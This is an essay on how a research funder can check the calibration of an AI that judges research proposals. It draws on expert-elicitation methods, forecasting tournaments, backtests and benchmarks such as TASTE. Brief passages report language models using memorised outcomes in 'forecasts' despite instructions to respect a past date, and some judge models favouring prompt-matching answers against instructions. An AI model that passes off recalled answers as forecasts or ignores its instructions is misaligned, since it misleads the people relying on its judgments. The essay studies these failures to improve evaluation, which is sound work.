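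To test the teacher, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels on 185 changes at random. The teacher reduced the share of wrong labels only to 20%. It dropped 13 of the 24 merged changes mislabeled "abandoned" but kept 19 of the 22 abandoned changes mislabeled "merged", so most of the errors that made bad changes look successful remained.

The researchers then used real merge decisions to retune an existing judge. On 17 recent changes not used in the tuning, agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.51, though with so few cases the true gain could be close to zero. On 16 changes from older versions of the agent's workflow, agreement fell from 0.50 to −0.02, so the tuning did not carry over from one period to another. The old judge's verdicts could have influenced the merge decisions, but the gain was slightly larger on changes from before those verdicts became part of the workflow, so such influence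 doesn't explain it.

A filter like the teacher would make a test of overconfidence misleading. It dropped 60% of the changes abandoned after review, but only 5.5% of the merged ones. Suppose the funder filtered the stretched version's upper group at the same rates. About 284 of the 300 successes would remain, but only 80 of the 200 failures, so the measured success rate would be 78% instead of 60%. The filter removes failures that nobody could have predicted from the file, and an overconfident assessor allows for too few of them.

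## Does accuracy on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

All the proxies so far measured something about the projects themselves. If new projects will produce nothing measurable for years, the funder can instead test its AI on questions that already have answers, such as whether past projects succeeded. It must then assume that the AI's 90% predictions will come true as often for new proposals as they did on the test questions. Anyone who trusts a forecaster's track record makes a similar assumption.

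### What has to stay the same

Call the questions with known answers the source and the new ones the target. The assumption is that, for every judgment p,

P(success | judgment p, target) = P(success | judgment p, source).

Correcting an AI's confidence using its past accuracy works only if that accuracy carries over. If 75% of the AI's 90% judgments came true on past projects, 75% must come true on the new ones. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that nothing in the new judgments can guarantee this. Suppose the new judgments all look the same and get the same score. The data would be identical whether 25% or 75% of them came true, so any correction method would return the same probability in both cases. That probability would be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

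The assumption can fail even when neither the AI nor the science has changed. Suppose the AI's 90% judgments come true 95% of the time in biology and 75% of the time in physics. If three-quarters of the past projects it put at 90% were in biology, it looks calibrated, because 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 75% = 90%. If three-quarters of the new projects it puts at 90% are in physics, only 80% will succeed. The funder can correct for this by giving each past physics project nine times the weight of each biology project. But that works only if the success rates within each field still hold and the past record includes every kind of project in the new batch.

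### Seed questions

Risk analysts have a formal version of this strategy, the "classical model", which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts estimate unknown quantities, such as how often a new type of valve will fail, by giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. They do the same for *seed questions*, which come from the same field and have answers that the analyst knows but the experts don't.

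The three percentiles divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If an expert answers N seed questions and the observed shares are sᵢ instead of the expected pᵢ, the analyst calculates

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get a test statistic at least as large as the one observed, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table gives the scores for ten seed questions when the errors are split evenly between too high and too low.

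| True answers outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.55 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

A second score, informativeness, measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat one. An expert's weight in the combined forecast is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Informativeness usually varies between experts by a factor of a few, while calibration scores vary by factors of hundreds, so sharper distributions can't make up for poor calibration. The expert who missed six answers would have to be about 300 times as informative as the one who missed none to get the same weight.

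Weighting experts by their performance on some seed questions may not improve predictions on others. Robert Clemen tested this in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) by leaving out one seed question at a time, weighting the experts by their performance on the rest, and predicting the missing answer. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 past studies. Luck alone would produce at least nine wins about 21% of the time.

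Cooke objected that this test is biased against the method. For example, leaving out one of the misses of the expert who missed four answers raises that expert's calibration score from 0.10 to 0.27, while leaving out one of the hits lowers it to 0.06. The expert therefore gets more weight on the questions they got wrong than on the ones they got right.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, instead used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, judged by the product of the calibration and informativeness scores. The combined forecasts were about twice as informative as those from equal weighting, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high. The method won because its large gain in sharpness outweighed a slight loss in calibration,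 so someone who cared more about calibration could prefer equal weights.

Cross-validation also tests only whether performance carries over from one seed question to another. The same analyst chose all the seed questions from the same field, and all of them have answers. If the question that matters is about a reactor nobody has built, cross-validation doesn't test whether performance carries over to it.

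### From months to decades

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about near-term events and threats to humanity up to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved and compared each participant's accuracy with their long-run risk estimates. All the correlations were close to zero.

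Forecasting skill may still carry over, because the correlation measures whether accurate forecasters tend to give higher or lower estimates of risk, not whether their estimates are closer to the truth. Suppose the true risk is 5%, and the accurate half of the participants all say 5%, while the other half are split evenly between 1% and 9%. The correlation between accuracy and estimated risk is then zero, even though the accurate forecasters are exactly right about the risk.

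The resolved questions were also a weak test of skill. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If a tenth of the variation in measured accuracy reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as a correlation of about 0.09, which a sample of 169 would usually be too small to detect.

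Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events. Nobody would rely on the no-change rule for questions about human extinction, however good its record, and there is little more reason to trust a forecaster with the same record on the same questions.

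The largest misses were on AI. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to the results AI systems actually achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

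All four results reflect a single surprise, the speed of AI progress, so they are weaker evidence for the experts over the superforecasters than the roughly 65 to 1 they would provide if they were independent. The experts may also have done better because they expected faster technological change in general. They were further off than the superforecasters on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable power was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with $4.50 from the superforecasters and an actual cost of $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

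*False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, acknowledges another limit to tournament evidence. The American intelligence tournaments that made superforecasters famous used questions that resolved quickly, about events that experts had given a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Nobody had tested whether the same methods help predict rare catastrophes, and Tetlock and colleagues saw statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink as events become rarer.

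In their rough model, a superforecaster raises the alarm for half of the events that will happen and 16% of those that won't. How often an alarm is right depends heavily on the base rate. If 30% of the events happen, 57% of alarms are right, but if one in a thousand happens, only 0.3% are. The forecaster discriminates equally well in both cases, but applying the 57% learned from the common events to the rare ones would be wildly overconfident.

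Direct evidence about forecasts over decades is scarce. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored judgments from 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time where specialists had no advantage even in the short run. This is some evidence that a short-run advantage can indicate a longer-run one, at least within a topic. However, the study covers only two topics and one run of history, and both topics change slowly, which makes long-range forecasting easier.

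### Backtests and remembered answers

A funder can backtest an AI by showing it proposals from 2012, telling it to answer as if it were 2012, and comparing its judgments with what happened. This can give the AI a ten-year record in an afternoon, but the model may have read about the results during training.

Suppose the new version only makes the old judgments more extreme, so that unfamiliar projects it rates at 90% succeed 60% of the time and those it rates at 10% succeed 40% of the time. The funder backtests it on 1,000 past projects, half of which succeeded. The model memorized the outcomes of 750 of them in training, and it gives 90% to those successes and 10% to those failures. Its 90% group then contains 375 memorized successes and 125 other projects, of which 75 succeeded, for a total of 450 successes out of 500. The backtest shows perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.09, but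 the score on new proposals would be 0.33. If the model had memorized half as many outcomes, 75% of the projects it rated at 90% in the backtest would have succeeded, and the results would look like the mixture of better discrimination and overconfidence.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that language models could recall exact values of economic statistics from before their training cut-off, and still used such knowledge in "forecasts" when told to respect a historical date. Hiding names didn't reliably help either, because the models could often work out from small clues which company a text described. Successful research projects also leave more of a record than failed ones, so a model could do well by giving a low probability of success to any project it had never heard of.

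A model that searches the web can find the answer in a page that someone has updated since the supposed date of the forecast. The choice of questions can also reveal answers, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Suppose a backtest in 2026 uses only questions that already have an answer, and one of them is "Will this project succeed by 2035?" Only a success could settle that question before 2035, so the answer must be yes.

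The cleanest remedy is to use only events from after the model's training data ended. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong) did this with Polymarket questions and found less resolution on the later questions. That would be expected if memory had helped with the earlier ones, but the later questions may also have been harder. *IdeaTaste* (2026) applies the same idea to research. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature that stopped in 2025, and the benchmark compared them with papers published in 2026. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. A match shows that a model predicted what researchers would work on, not that it predicted what would succeed.

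This remedy can't produce a ten-year record for a new model. If the model's training data ends in 2026, the first clean test of its ten-year forecasts comes in 2036. The funder could train another model only on text from before 2016 and test that, but would have to assume that its calibration carried over to the new model. Testing on unpublished results, like those in OpenAI's Bio-Probe, avoids the problem where such results exist.

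### Corrections borrowed from other tasks

Afrin and Shihab measured how well corrections carry over between tasks with known answers. Their AI judges read answers to questions in eight areas, including mathematics, programming and summarising, and stated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers fitted a correction on one area and tested it on another, for 1,176 combinations of judge, areas and answering model. The table covers the main set of 448 combinations, which used eight small open judges.

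| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve fitted on one other area | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature fitted on one other area | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature fitted on all seven other areas | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature fitted on 16 items from the same area | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a single number, carried over much better than the logistic curve. This is probably because the curve also captures the overall success rate in the area where it was fitted, and that rate can be quite wrong elsewhere.

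The gains look large mainly because the judges started badly. Their average Brier score was 0.414, and the best correction brought it to about 0.243, barely better than always saying 50%. Borrowed corrections were riskier for stronger judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, and a logistic curve from another area made its score worse by 0.052. The same kind of curve fitted on 16 items from the right area improved it by 0.052. This is only one model, but it suggests that a funder with a good AI should be especially wary of correcting it with data from a different task.

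Afrin and Shihab also looked for a warning sign that a correction would fail. The most obvious candidate, the difference in the share of correct answers between the two areas, had a correlation of only 0.25 with the change in score, with an interval that included zero. The correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Reweighting the source items, as in the biology and physics example, had no effect. A simple classifier could almost always identify a question's area from its text, so there were no similar items to give extra weight to. A formal test that can prove a correction has failed caught only 13% of failures, even with 1,024 labelled items.

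Sixteen labels from the target task helped more than any of this. About that many outcomes are enough to reveal that a judge claiming 90% confidence is right only 60% of the time. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) examined how many labels it takes to correct the combined verdict of a panel of 38 to 174 AI judges. With one kind of correction curve, performance improved sharply at about 30 labels. Keeping the weak judges also worked better than dropping them, because a judge that is reliably wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, once labels show that its verdicts should be reversed.

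Gains this large are hard to believe, though. On one benchmark, a majority vote that was right on about 70% of pairs had a logarithmic score of 0.023 after correction, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 98%. A smooth curve that only adjusts confidence can hardly achieve that unless nearly all the correct labels were the same or the vote's cut-off was badly placed. The figure of 30 labels is therefore a poor guide for the funder. Li also drew the labels at random from the items under test. The funder can't do that, because its quick projects will produce results first, and those may be easier to judge.

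### Artificial items with a known order

If the funder can't find test items with known answers, it can make its own. It could take a sound proposal and write versions with half the sample, no control group, or both. It would know how the versions should rank, even without knowing any version's chance of success, much as Rilke and Sliwka knew the intended quality of their artificial job applications.

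*Align Before You Combine* (2026) uses artificial items to put several scorers on a common scale. It gives each relevant feature a few ordered levels, builds every combination, and runs each scorer on all of them. It then uses the mean and standard deviation of each scorer's results to standardise that scorer's scores on real items, and averages the standardised scores. The computation needed rises quickly, since eight features with five levels each give 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations.

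On house prices, tumour diagnoses and wine ratings, this method beat averaging the raw scores. It did about as well as standardising with the real items, so its main advantage is that the scale doesn't shift when the mix of items does. The method assumes that raising any given feature always moves the quality being judged in the same direction. But more pages of methods might improve a thin proposal and make a long one worse, in which case the known order would be wrong.

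Even a correct ranking shows only that the AI can discriminate between the versions, since an AI that rates three versions of a proposal 45%, 50% and 55% passes just as well as one that rates them 10%, 50% and 90%. The test can show that an AI misses a particular flaw, which would be strong evidence against extreme ratings that supposedly rest on spotting such flaws. But an AI that catches the flaws the funder planted may still miss ones the funder didn't think of.

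### Expert preferences as the answer key

TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety proposals, avoids the transfer problem by directly testing the judgment that matters, but it has to use researchers' opinions as the answers. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, which were scored by ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. At first, two researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, the judgments a researcher held with strong confidence matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. Keeping only pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and limiting how often any proposal could appear, left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

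Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, matched the chosen labels on 60% of pairs. A judge choosing at random would do that well about 3% of the time, so the best of 19 independent random judges would reach 60% about four times in ten. Two other results suggest that Fable 5's score isn't just luck. It rose from 48% to 60% when the model reasoned for longer, and Baig and colleagues report a score of 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different prompts. That implies only about four correct choices on the other 18 pairs, where the models seem to have favoured the proposal that answered the prompt more directly, despite instructions not to.

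Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on agreement with these researchers, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. But with 92 overlapping pairs, a score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and about one of the 19 models would fall outside that range by luck.

A low score could also mean that some of the labels are wrong. Suppose the researchers are equally accurate and make independent errors. Then 77% agreement means, by the formula for two AIs that agree, that each is right about 87% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels. A model that matched 60% would be right on about 64% of pairs. A perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident, because the judgments it made with 90% confidence would match the labels only about 79% of the time.

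If the researchers share a blind spot, the benchmark can rank a worse judge above a better one. Suppose ten years of results would overturn 30% of the labels. A perfect judge would then score 70%, lower than the researchers' 77%, and a funder choosing models by this benchmark would prefer one that shared the blind spot.

A larger set of labels doesn't remove this difficulty. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. That reduces the role of luck, but the scores are still opinions. The reviewers had also read the finished papers, so their scores may reflect results that nobody could have known from the proposals.

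Expert labels can show whether a model could stand in for the experts' feedback, which TASTE was built to measure. They can also help explain a model's mistakes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 points, and the models that changed most tended to agree least with the researchers. But a model that disagrees with the experts for a good reason is still marked wrong. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements among the researchers to someone misreading a proposal, which a conversation can fix. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and only doing the research could show who was right.
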